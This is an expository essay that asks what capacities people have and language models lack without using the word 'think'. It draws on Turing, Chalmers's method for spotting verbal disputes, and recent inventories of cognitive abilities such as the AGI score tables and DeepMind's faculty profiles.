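# What People Can Do That Language Models Cannot, Stated Without the Word "Think"

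## Asking the question without the word "think"

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, trained to predict text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on language models, answer questions, write programs and hold conversations, and people argue about whether they think. A common answer, given in Open Forum's *Why deep mind can’t think* (2026), is that language models "do not think, understand, or know what they are saying". Masley (2026) gives the opposite answer in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, but does not claim that the models have experiences. On whether models understand what they read and write, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that "the field remains deeply divided".

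"Think" is a poor word for such an argument because people use it for things as different as adding up a bill, weighing a job offer, daydreaming and merely holding an opinion. So it is reasonable to ask anyone who says that language models do not think to restate the claim without the word, by naming a capacity that people have and the models lack. A capacity here is something that a person or a machine can reliably bring about under stated conditions. If the speaker can name one, others can check the claim. If not, the claim may be only about the word, or about something, such as conscious experience, for which there are no plainer terms.

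### Turing's substitute and the game of Taboo

The best-known attempt to avoid the word is Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which begins with the question "Can machines think?" Turing chose not to answer by defining the terms, because definitions based on ordinary usage would reduce the question to an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to say which is which, while the man tries to bring about the wrong answer. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. He believed the original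 question was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", though he also expected that by the end of the century people would talk of machines thinking without being contradicted.

Unlike the original question, this game is something people can actually play, but its result depends heavily on who is judging. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, holds that there is no such thing as "the" Turing test, only a family of similar tests, and that a trusting user in friendly conversation will pass a machine that an expert looking for weak spots will fail. Failing also doesn't show that the machine lacks anything important. Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. An interrogator who identifies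 the machine learns that something gave it away, perhaps arithmetic that was too good, but not which capacity it lacks.

Later in the same paper, Turing listed specific abilities that people said no machine would ever have, including enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, and being the subject of its own thought. He remarked that people usually offer no support for such statements. Learning from experience and monitoring one's own thought are still serious candidates for abilities that people have and language models lack.

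The party game Taboo suggests a less formal method. A player has to get a partner to say a word without using that word or any of five related words printed on the card. In an argument, the equivalent rule is to avoid the disputed word and its short synonyms, and to describe what one would observe and what goes on inside the thing. In the old puzzle about a tree that falls in an empty forest, one person says that it makes a sound and another says that it does not. Without the word "sound", the first says that the air vibrates and the second says that nobody has an experience of hearing, and neither has any reason to deny the other's claim. The rule covers synonyms because a speaker who replaces "think" with "truly comprehend" is still relying on the disputed idea.

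### Chalmers's method of elimination

The philosopher David Chalmers turned this habit into a procedure in *Verbal Disputes*, which starts from an example of William James's. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and onlookers quarrel over whether the man goes round the squirrel. They agree about every movement that the man and the squirrel make, and they quarrel only because they disagree about what "go round" means. This is roughly what Chalmers means by a verbal dispute.

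To test whether a dispute over a sentence is verbal with respect to a particular term, the parties stop using that term and look for a new sentence they still disagree about. The new disagreement must be part of the original one and must not itself be about words. If they find such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can argue about the new sentence instead. If it is unclear whether the new disagreement is verbal, they bar the suspect words in the new sentence too and repeat the test. If they find no such sentence, the dispute was wholly verbal, with one exception.

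Chalmers offers a working test for when a dispute over one sentence, S′, is "part of" a dispute over another, S. If the parties came to agree that S′ is true, they would, if reasonable, agree that S is true, and if they came to agree that S′ is false, they would agree that S is false. He excludes cases in which the link depends on language. For example, two people might disagree over whether Pluto is a planet only because they disagree over who is president of the astronomical society, whose rulings on the word they both accept. Learning who the president is would end their argument only by telling them how to use "planet".

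Questions of the form "What is X?" allow a quicker version, which Chalmers calls the subscript gambit. Each party's definition gets its own label. If one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices, the first becomes freedom₁ and the second freedom₂. One then asks whether the philosophers disagree about anything stated with the labels, such as whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂. One of them may object that this dodges the question of which is *really* freedom. Chalmers answers that once they agree on all the properties of both, including their value, the only remaining question is how people use the word "freedom", which is a matter for linguists and survey-takers.

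How people use a word can still be worth arguing about. A court has to decide what counts as murder, and it makes a practical difference whether a community calls an act torture. The use of "think" may have some of the same practical importance. Open Forum raises the concern that talk of thinking machines will distort how people assign responsibility when AI is used in high-stakes settings. That is a reason to argue openly about how the word should be used.

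The exception is what Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language's only predicate were "tall", speakers barred from using it could not state a disagreement about height, even if they had one. English has far more words, but Chalmers thinks it too runs out in a few places. Suppose two people disagree over whether mice are conscious. If they can't use "conscious", they will say that mice do or do not have experiences, or that there is or is not something it is like to be a mouse, which only restates their original claims. Chalmers calls this a bedrock dispute and regards it as a real one. Moral disputes over what people ought to do may be of the same kind. He adds that a speaker can only rarely claim that a dispute is bedrock, and that he has no foolproof way of telling which concepts are bedrock. On consciousness he disagrees with Daniel Dennett, who held that once all the questions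 about functions such as discrimination and verbal report are answered, any further question is empty.

As Chalmers himself says, the method is a guide and not a proof. In *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness* (2018), Vermeulen argues that accounts like Chalmers's, which focus on the meaning of the disputed sentence, miss some merely verbal disputes.

### What a language model is

To apply the method to "language models do not think", we first need to know what a language model is. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) sets out the parts. Training begins with prediction. The model receives a stretch of text, divided into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the network,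 so that the model would have given that token a slightly higher probability. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. The common remark that a model is "just a next-token predictor" describes this step correctly, leaving aside the word "just".

Developers then train the model further on instructions paired with good responses. They also have human raters, or an automatic check in subjects like mathematics, score the model's outputs, and they adjust the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Lin stresses that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so the finished model contains no neutral original. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so what a user types into a chatbot doesn't change them.

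The context does change during use. It is the text that the model can read while it produces its next output, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. A program picks one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Many recent models produce a long stretch of working this way before they give an answer. Later steps can draw on that working, much as a person doing long division relies on the figures already on the paper.

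A chatbot is a system, which here means a model together with its instructions, tools, stored notes and the program that runs it all. If the model's output contains a search query, the program can run the search and put the results in the context. The program can also save a remark about a user's nut allergy in a file and insert it into a later conversation, without changing the model's weights. An agent is a system that takes actions in several steps toward a goal and receives their results as it goes.

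A claim can be true of a language model but false of the system built around it. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connected a language model to the databases of a US biotechnology centre. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Anyone who claimed, given those results, that "it" could not answer genomics questions would have had to specify whether they meant the model or the system.

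### Two people and a seating plan

Suppose Marta asks a chatbot to seat forty wedding guests at five tables of eight, with a dozen conditions on who must or must not sit together. The chatbot writes out a trial arrangement, checks it against the list, finds two cousins who don't speak to each other at the same table, swaps one of them and returns a plan that meets every condition. Marta says it thought the problem through. Paul, who watched the whole thing, says it doesn't think. They agree to stop using the words "think", "reason", "understand" and "realise".

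Their dispute may disappear once they explain what they mean by "think." Paul is denying that there was any experience behind the words, such as puzzlement, or relief when the plan came right. Marta's definition is roughly the one in James Somers's essay in *The New Yorker*. *When it Comes to AI* reports that definition as the use of a "compressed model of the world" to predict what will happen. If we call Marta's meaning think₁ and Paul's think₂, Paul is content to say that the chatbot thinks₁, and Marta doubts as much as he does that it thinks₂. They disagree only about which meaning deserves the word.

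They may find instead that they expect different things to happen. Paul might object to think₁ because "model of the world" needs a second round. Applying the phrase to a seating plan, Marta says that if one table loses a seat, the system will change the plan in the right places. Paul says that it will not. In his view, the system produced something that looks like the many seating plans in its training text, and a late change that conflicts with early choices will break the plan. Their S′ is then: *given forty guests, twelve conditions and a thirteenth that arrives after the plan is finished, this system returns a plan that meets all thirteen at least as often as adults who have the same information and an hour.* The sentence contains none of the barred words. Marta and Paul can write fifty new problems that have solutions, give them to the chatbot and some volunteers, and mark the answers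 with a short program.

Suppose that the chatbot does as well as the volunteers and Paul still says that it does not think. By Chalmers's test, the seating problem was then never part of his disagreement with Marta, because they now agree about it and still disagree about the original sentence. Paul needs to give her another S′. He is free to do so, but he can no longer cite seating plans as what he had in mind.

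Marta and Paul might also agree about the results of every test, and about how the network produced them, while Marta suspects that the system has some faint sort of experience and Paul is sure that it has none. If they bar the word "experience", they can restate the disagreement using "feels" or "is aware", but if they bar those too, they have no way left to state it. On Dennett's view, they then no longer disagree about anything, while on Chalmers's view they still disagree about something that no number of seating plans bears on directly.

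Actual arguments tend to mix these cases, and Chalmers allows for disputes that are only partly verbal. He also notes that agreement can be verbal. Two people who both say that language models do not think may still disagree as much as Marta and Paul do, if one expects the model to fail at the seating plan and the other expects it to succeed without feeling anything.

### The diagnosis that the dispute is verbal

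Several writers have concluded that the dispute over "understand" is largely about what the word means. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), neither "understanding" nor "thinking" has an agreed definition, and the same machine can have understanding on one account and lack it on another. An undated forum post from 2024 or earlier, *Whether LLMs “understand” anything is mostly a terminological dispute*, separates four claims that people make with the word: that the weights encode a representation of the particular thing in question; that they encode a much more general ability that can deal with many unrelated things; that this general ability comes with a distinction between the system's picture of the world and the world itself; and that it comes with the slow, explicit working that people use when quick answers fail. The post's judgments about which of these the models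 of the day had achieved are now out of date, but the four claims remain distinct, and evidence could bear on each.

*Do Zombies Understand?* (Goldstein and Stanovsky, 2024) presents a thought experiment about a chatbot, Z, that runs on ordinary hardware and only performs mathematical operations on its input. Its code, weights and training data are open to inspection. Z excels on every existing test of language ability and will excel on any future one, but it seems to have no experiences. The paper suggests that people who say Z understands are using a functional definition, under which a model understands a task if it performs it at least as well as a human expert, and that people who say Z doesn't understand also require the model to be conscious. When the two groups argue about real chatbots, they therefore mean different things by "understand".

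An obvious objection is that whether Z understands depends on how it works. If Z only looked up its answers in a huge table, many people would refuse to say that it understands, for reasons unrelated to consciousness. Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that Z could not work like that. A finite machine can store only finitely many answers, but language allows infinitely many meaningful texts, so a look-up table must fail somewhere, whereas Z by definition does not fail where people succeed. This reply holds for Z, but it doesn't rule out a look-up table in a real system that has passed a few thousand test questions, some of which may have been in its training text. That is why Marta and Paul need new problems.

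Their sorting of opinions is also open to doubt in places. They cite a passage by the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors, which says that people use language by recognising one another's beliefs and intentions, as evidence for the consciousness camp. But listeners recognise intentions well or badly, and one could test a machine for this ability, so the passage can be read as a disagreement about capacities. The functional definition also has a difficulty, because it uses experts as the standard. Most people who play chess lose to experts, so by this definition they do not understand chess.

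Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, writes that if a dispute is merely verbal, the right thing is to declare it over. That would be premature for language models. Z passes every test by stipulation, so people can disagree only about whether it is conscious and what words mean. Existing language models pass some tests and fail others. Knowing that one speaker uses "understand" to mean performance and another uses it to mean experience doesn't tell us which tests the models fail, or whether people would pass them.

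### Describing a capacity by its function

To state such a difference, we need a way to describe capacities without using the word "think". Turing gives a small example, though he used it for another purpose. In his machine, a wheel clicks through a third of a turn every second unless someone holds it still with a lever, and a lamp lights in one of the wheel's three positions. A table can describe the whole machine.

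| Position now | Next position, lever off | Next position, lever on | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | dark |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | dark |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | lit |

The table gives the inputs, the outputs and the internal states, and what follows from each input in each state. It is a functional description because it leaves out what the parts are made of, so it fits both a brass wheel and a few lines of software. It includes the internal states because outward behaviour at a single moment does not always distinguish them. The lamp is dark in both positions 1 and 2, but with the lever off, the light is two clicks away in one position and one click away in the other.

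Describing a capacity also requires a standard of success. In the seating problem, the inputs are the guests, the conditions and the late change, the output is a plan, and the standard is that the plan meets all thirteen conditions as often as the volunteers' plans do. If Paul suspects that the system is copying old plans, he can add a requirement on its internal states. For example, he can require that the network or its written working contain a record of who sits where, and that changing this record change the plan to match. Lin uses "functional understanding" in a similar way, to mean roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks.

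Critics sometimes take this to imply a theory of mind that they reject. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces claims that machines have reached general intelligence to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role in producing behaviour and other states. But one can describe a capacity by its function without holding that function is all there is to the mind. Masley relies on a distinction from the philosopher Ned Block that helps to separate these claims. Access consciousness is the availability of information to many parts of a mind at once, and a functional description can capture it. Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to be someone. Turing's table contains nothing about what it is like to be a wheel, and a far longer table for a chatbot would contain nothing about what it is like to be a chatbot.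 Paul could accept every line of that longer table, and every test result, and still believe that the machine lacks experience.

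## The view that the missing capacities can be listed

Some people are sure that language models lack something that people have, and find it hard to say what. The writer of a forum post, *A bad definition of AGI*, describes asking a model to make a change. The model made it, and when the writer then asked whether the change had been a good idea, the reply was roughly "absolutely not". An intelligent hairdresser, the writer remarks, would not cut your hair exactly as you asked and then tell you that you look awful. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the whole range of human cognitive abilities.)

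Many psychologists and AI researchers believe they can list the capacities that models lack, rather than just point to odd behaviour. Psychologists have spent more than a century distinguishing human abilities, so researchers can test a model on each one and see which are missing. The gaps may not be permanent, and some of the people who compile such lists are trying to build machines that have none.

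### Getting language right and using it

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues divided what a speaker can do into two parts. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities. An English speaker knows that "blick" could be a word and "bnick" could not, that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are" even though the nearest noun is singular, and that "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine while "a days" is not. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to get things done in the world. It draws on formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and social cognition, which includes working out what other people know and want.

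The evidence for the division comes from brain scans and from people with brain damage. When people in a scanner read, hear or produce sentences, a connected set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, becomes active. These areas do not respond when the same people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code, listen to music or work out what someone else believes. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language to brain damage, can still play chess, do sums, reason about cause and effect and manage complicated social situations.

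So people can have skill with words without the skills that words serve, or the reverse. Mahowald and colleagues believed that the same could be true of a machine. They warned against inferring from fluent text that a reasoning mind produced it, and against inferring from poor reasoning that the machine has learned nothing about language. They judged that the models of the time had nearly reached human level in formal English, but that their functional competence was patchy in all four domains. More training text dramatically improved the models' formal English, but improved their functional competence much less reliably. The researchers argued that this was because a network can get very good at predicting the next word by mastering form, without having to master function.

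That list of failures is now out of date, most clearly for formal reasoning. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in ten days of November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, and proofs that separate major classes in algebraic complexity theory. Such systems have clearly mastered more than grammar. Their success doesn't refute the explanation, though, because Mahowald and colleagues were writing about what a network learns from predicting words. They had already noticed developers turning to other training methods and outside tools, and developers have since gone much further in that direction.

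### Modelling the world before learning to speak

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, one of Mahowald's co-authors, still holds that language models fall far short on functional competence. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) also says what he believes is missing. In his view, intelligence begins with the capacity to model a changing world, which means estimating its state, predicting what one's actions would do to it, and choosing actions that serve one's goals. Mice do this without language and with brains about a thousand times smaller than ours, and children do it before they can talk. Language comes later and greatly extends the capacity by letting people describe situations that nobody has met and borrow models that others have built. Companies that train language models instead begin with a mechanism that learns patterns in text, and hope that a model of the world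 will emerge from it. Tenenbaum calls the first route "growing up" and the second "scaling up".

He describes the capacity as an explicit calculation. Someone choosing what to do considers a sequence of actions *a* and the states *s* it might lead to. The value of the sequence is the sum over all states of *P(s | a) × R(s)*, minus *C(a)*, where *P(s | a)* is the probability of reaching a state, *R(s)* is the reward of being in it, and *C(a)* is the cost of the actions. The probabilities come partly from memory of how similar actions turned out and partly from simulation, which lets a person handle a case unlike any earlier one.

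People can look at a picture of a stack of blocks and judge whether it will fall. Peter Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick built a program that reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and simulates the next few moments with a rough physics engine of the kind used in video games. Its answers closely follow people's, and it needed no training on towers labelled with the right answers. The same method can predict whether a bump to a table will knock off more red blocks or more yellow ones. In a study published in January 2025, Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues gave simple problems of this kind to models that take both images and text. The models could name the colours of the blocks but struggled to match people's judgments of whether the stack was stable.

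People shown a new arrangement of objects can predict what will happen to it after a push, and the models did this badly. This difference can be stated without the word "think". But Schulze Buschoff and colleagues compared the models with people's judgments, and people misjudge towers too, so a model could predict falls better than people do and still match their judgments poorly. The models are also from early 2025 or before, so the finding needs repeating before anyone applies it to current models.

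Tenenbaum's group has tried to show how a mind could build such simulators when it needs them. Their prototype, called a model synthesis architecture, starts from a description of a canoe tournament in ordinary English, which might include that Val and Gale lost the first race to Sam and Kay. A language model turns the description into formal statements, suggests factors that might matter, such as strength and effort, and writes a small program that connects them by probabilities. Running the program gives an estimate of how strong Sam is. Volunteers then added surprises, such as that one competitor had caught a stomach virus or that another had just had an energy drink. The prototype extended its program to include these details, and its estimates came much closer to people's than those of a language model working in words alone.

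Tenenbaum describes the work as a first demonstration, and in the earlier experiments human scientists wrote at least part of the code for each domain. The prototype's implications for language models are also less clear than they seem, because a language model does most of the writing in it. If the missing capacity is building and running a small simulation, a language model that can run code already has most of the parts, so the gap may be in the network rather than in the system around it.

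His other evidence is how uneven the models are. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got every question right on the AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for high-school students, but scored below 75 per cent on a contest for third and fourth graders, a profile no person has. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, call this pattern "ability inversion". They caution that a model may fail a reasoning problem because of faulty reasoning, a lapse of memory or attention, or poor coordination between them. Researchers can use a low score on the children's contest to decide where to look, but they still have to find out which capacity failed.

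### Whether language builds the other abilities

Tenenbaum treats language as a late and powerful addition to a mind that already works. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, suggest that this may be backward, and that language helps make human intelligence what it is. They point out that words give people compact labels for abstract ideas, developed over many generations. Hardly anyone could invent number words, yet children learn them easily, and people without them struggle with exact quantities even if they live among people who count. A learner that gets good at predicting text therefore has to pick up much of what the writers knew about the world, including what causes what.

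Lupyan and colleagues also dispute what the brain evidence shows. Years of practice may have made an adult's language areas specialised, which would be compatible with language having shaped the rest of the mind along the way. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have trouble with spatial reasoning and with understanding other people's beliefs. Adults with aphasia do worse on some non-verbal reasoning tests and on tasks that require attention to a single feature, such as seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. Unlike these children, they have no pronounced trouble understanding other people's beliefs, so Lupyan and colleagues infer that language may help build that ability in childhood but not be needed to use it afterwards. They also draw an argument from language models. Researchers find specialised circuits for grammar inside the models, but it would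 be a mistake to conclude that a model's skill at medical diagnosis owes nothing to language.

Two accounts of aphasia that seem to conflict can both be true. Mahowald and colleagues say that people with severe aphasia can keep their other abilities, which a few clear cases are enough to show. Lupyan and colleagues say that aphasia often brings losses in particular kinds of reasoning. The finding that these losses are common weakens any argument that models have only the form of language because they were trained on text. Lupyan and colleagues would most like to see a test comparing networks trained on language with networks trained only on other material. They predict that the second kind would struggle with analogies and with understanding other people's minds. They accept that models read vastly more text than any person does, so a model with a human ability may have acquired it very differently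 from the way people do.

Language models can also be compared with children. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026), the psychologist Alison Gopnik sets out the remaining limits of AI in three stories, about a golem, stone soup and a digital child. Gopnik has long studied how young children learn what causes what by trying things. A four-year-old knows no calculus and little history, and would do badly on most examinations that a language model passes, so a list of capacities that the child has and the model lacks can't include what those examinations measure.

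### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed list with scores for models. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. It takes the abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, on which most major intelligence tests now rely. Psychologists developed the theory through factor analysis. They gave many tests to many people, looked for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well, and treated each group as a sign of an underlying ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and more than eighty narrow ones at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues started from a table of sixteen broad abilities, dropped six physical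 or sensory ones, including smell and touch, and made the ten abilities on their list from the rest.

Each of the ten is worth 10 points, so the total is a percentage.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
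| Mathematics | Solve competition algebra problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reverse a list after adding an item | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retell a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil in a minute; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the same shape after a rotation | 0 | 4 |
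| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's ten published scores add up to 57 per cent, which is also the total on Hendrycks and colleagues' web page for the definition, though some discussions of the paper give 58.

The points come from smaller tests with stated thresholds. For example, induction, the discovery of a rule from examples, is worth 4 of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning. It is tested with Raven's matrices, which are patterns to complete, and the model takes the test once in pictures and once in words. Each version earns nothing below the human median, 1 point from the median up to the 90th percentile, and 2 points above that. GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 points. It got full marks for deduction, common sense and theory of mind, which is working out what another person knows, such as whether Mary, who picks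 up a can of crisps and walks to the till, knows that the crisps inside are mouldy. By these tests, much of what Mahowald and colleagues had found missing was present by October 2025.

The clearest gap is in storing new memories. The examiner tells the model a story, a phone number or a set of steps, then asks about it in a new session so that the model can't read the answer in its context. This is typically after 48 hours' worth of other experience. Internet search and other outside tools have to be off. Both models scored zero on every part. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the condition to amnesia and describe very long contexts as a way of covering it up. Whether stored notes would count as remembering depends on whether one is testing the model or the whole system.

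Some papers object to adding up the scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system could earn 9 points for speed while being unable to retain anything from one session to the next, and doubts that anyone would call it generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) keeps the ten scores but combines them using the generalised mean, which raises each score to a power *p*, averages the results and takes the *p*-th root of that average. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, 57 for GPT-5. With *p* = ½ it is about 49. As *p* approaches zero it becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any of the ten scores is zero. *Coherence based measure of AGI*, a shorter version of the argument, averages over a range of such powers and gives GPT-5 about 24 per cent. The total is also of little use for identifying what people have and models lack.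 Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that it can mislead, and recommend reporting all ten scores.

A deeper problem is that full marks on this list describe a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on it, as Hendrycks and colleagues say. Full marks on Raven's matrices require a 90th-percentile score, which about nine people in ten would miss, and many people would also fail the competition algebra. A model can therefore lose points for lacking something that most people lack too, so a score of 57 can't mean that an ordinary adult has the other 43 points.

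Factor analysis can also miss abilities that everyone shares, because it detects abilities by how people differ. An ability that all healthy adults had to exactly the same degree would not affect the correlations between their test scores, however important it was. Yet one would hope to find such abilities on a list of things that people have and models lack. Hendrycks and colleagues also do not assume that AI systems share the human pattern in which a good score on on-the-spot reasoning predicts good scores elsewhere, which is partly why they give the ten abilities equal weight.

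### Ten faculties and a sample of people

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose dealing with the problem of the standard by measuring people on the same tasks. They draw on a wider range of psychology and neuroscience than intelligence testing alone, and name eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about, monitoring and controlling one's own mental processes) and executive functions, which include planning and holding back a habitual response. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. They hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

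The protocol has three stages. Examiners first test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty, vary in format and difficulty, and stay secret so that developers cannot train on them, and a third party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, the examiners give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they score the system and each person on every faculty and build a profile of the percentage of people the system outscores on each one. For example, if a system beats 420 of 1,000 adults on the metacognition tasks, it is at the 42nd percentile, below the median, so the profile shows a weakness in metacognition even if the system beats 990 of them at reasoning.

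A profile like this would come close to what Paul needs, since it would give the capacity, the people used for comparison and the size of the difference. But Burnell and colleagues print profiles of three hypothetical systems: one with clear weaknesses, one above the human median on everything, and one above the best person in the sample on everything. They say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that many of the existing good tests are public, so models may have trained on them. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the announcement that accompanied the framework, Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these four faculties and of executive functions. zxsimon, one of the winners, writes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* that entrants designed benchmarks for single faculties. These benchmarks provide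 material for the first stage, but the sampling of people still has to be done.

*AwarenessBench* (2026) compares real models of that year with groups of people on a range of cognitive functions. The best models equalled the human groups on many functions and sometimes beat them, but lagged on metacognition and self-awareness. Scores also varied far more among the models. Averaged across functions, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was 45.27 points for the models and 9.44 for the human groups. Part of that difference may arise because the human scores are group averages, which vary less than individual scores. Burnell and colleagues found few good tests of metacognition, so the result helps to fill a gap, but it doesn't show where any model would rank in a representative sample of adults.

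### How the lists compare

Fang and colleagues offer a third inventory, with 14 domains and 91 narrower skills. They arrange the domains in layers according to which abilities children develop first and which support others. All three inventories include perception, memory and reasoning, but they otherwise divide the mind quite differently.

| Capacity | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
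|---|---|---|---|
| Retaining new information | An ability of its own, 10 points | Shared between learning and memory | Part of memory |
| Planning | 1 point within reasoning | Part of executive functions | A domain, with decision-making |
| Monitoring one's own knowledge | No entry; 4 points for not inventing facts | A faculty | A domain |
| Working out what others believe | 2 points within reasoning | Part of social cognition | A domain |
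| Mathematics | An ability of its own, 10 points | Within reasoning and problem solving | No domain of its own |
| Speed | An ability of its own, 10 points | Measured separately from the ten | No domain of its own |
| Moral reasoning | No entry | No faculty of its own | A domain |

These choices determine how large a gap looks. A model that could not plan at all would lose one point on the first list and have a weak executive faculty on the second. The lists also depend on where researchers have looked. Fang and colleagues sorted 15,934 conference papers on language models by the abilities studied. Reasoning and the meaning of language each appeared in more than a fifth of the papers, while six of the 14 domains appeared in fewer than 2 per cent. In those domains, nobody has enough evidence to say whether the models match people.

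Other researchers list only the gaps. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, name five: keeping and revising an internal state over time, pursuing goals without outside direction, self-monitoring, interacting with an environment, and learning from experience. Their survey is a useful catalogue of complaints, but some of its wording needs to be restated as observable behaviour. They write that current systems lack "a consistent, revisable internal belief state", and checking this requires knowing what a system with such a state would do differently. For example, one could tell a system that a meeting has moved from Tuesday to Thursday and see whether it also moves the train booking that depended on the meeting.

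The more developed lists sometimes have the same problem. Burnell and colleagues say that their taxonomy concerns what a system can accomplish, not how. Yet they also say that automatic pattern matching would not usually count as reasoning, which is a condition on how the system reaches its result. They define reading comprehension as the ability to "understand" written language. They also list thought generation, the production of internal thoughts that guide decisions, and concede that it may be impossible to evaluate. To say that language models lack this capacity would be to repeat the original claim that they cannot think.

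Other entries are already stated in terms of observable behaviour. Measuring confidence calibration requires only a set of answers, the probability that the speaker gave to each, and a record of which were right. Hendrycks and colleagues' list awards a point for "adaptation" based on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which one sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told the rule, and hears only "right" or "wrong". After a while the rule changes without warning. A system earns the point if it makes fewer than 15 errors, and GPT-5 did not earn it. Fang and colleagues try to put their whole inventory into this form. They keep a term such as emotion or perception only where they can tie it to something observable in a model's behaviour, and they say that using the term does not credit the model with the experience.

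The fault in the hairdresser's example is hard to find on any of these lists. The model could tell that the change was bad, since it said so when asked, but it did not volunteer this. Burnell and colleagues would class this as a propensity, something a system tends to do, and they leave propensities out of their taxonomy while calling them important. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the psychometric definition for its precise choice of comparison group but objects that it does not specify whether doing something only when prompted is enough. Prompted performance is not enough in one of the memory tests, which requires the model to apply a user's preferences a week later without a reminder. If what people find missing in language models is often a propensity, adding more abilities to a list will not reveal it.

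### A test with a cutoff date

A missing capacity can also be described through a test that people expect a machine to fail, before the capacity is named. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, proposed such a test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?"; Zhang, 2026) reports that he suggested training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* ("Hassabis, taken down by Google, changes his line on AGI"; Cheng, 2026) instead gives the cutoff as 1901 and the target as Einstein's papers of 1905. Hassabis does not expect the lack to last. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he now expects human-level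 cognition across a broad range of abilities in two to three years.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of phenomena that physicists could already observe, such as the way light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its answers described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of a quantum of light, but it mostly failed and repeated phrases that sounded like the physics of its time. Another team trained a model on text from before 1930 and found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because some documents had the wrong date or contained later material added during digitisation. Zhang, drawing on a report in *Nature*, concludes that AI is still a considerable way from an Einstein-style breakthrough.

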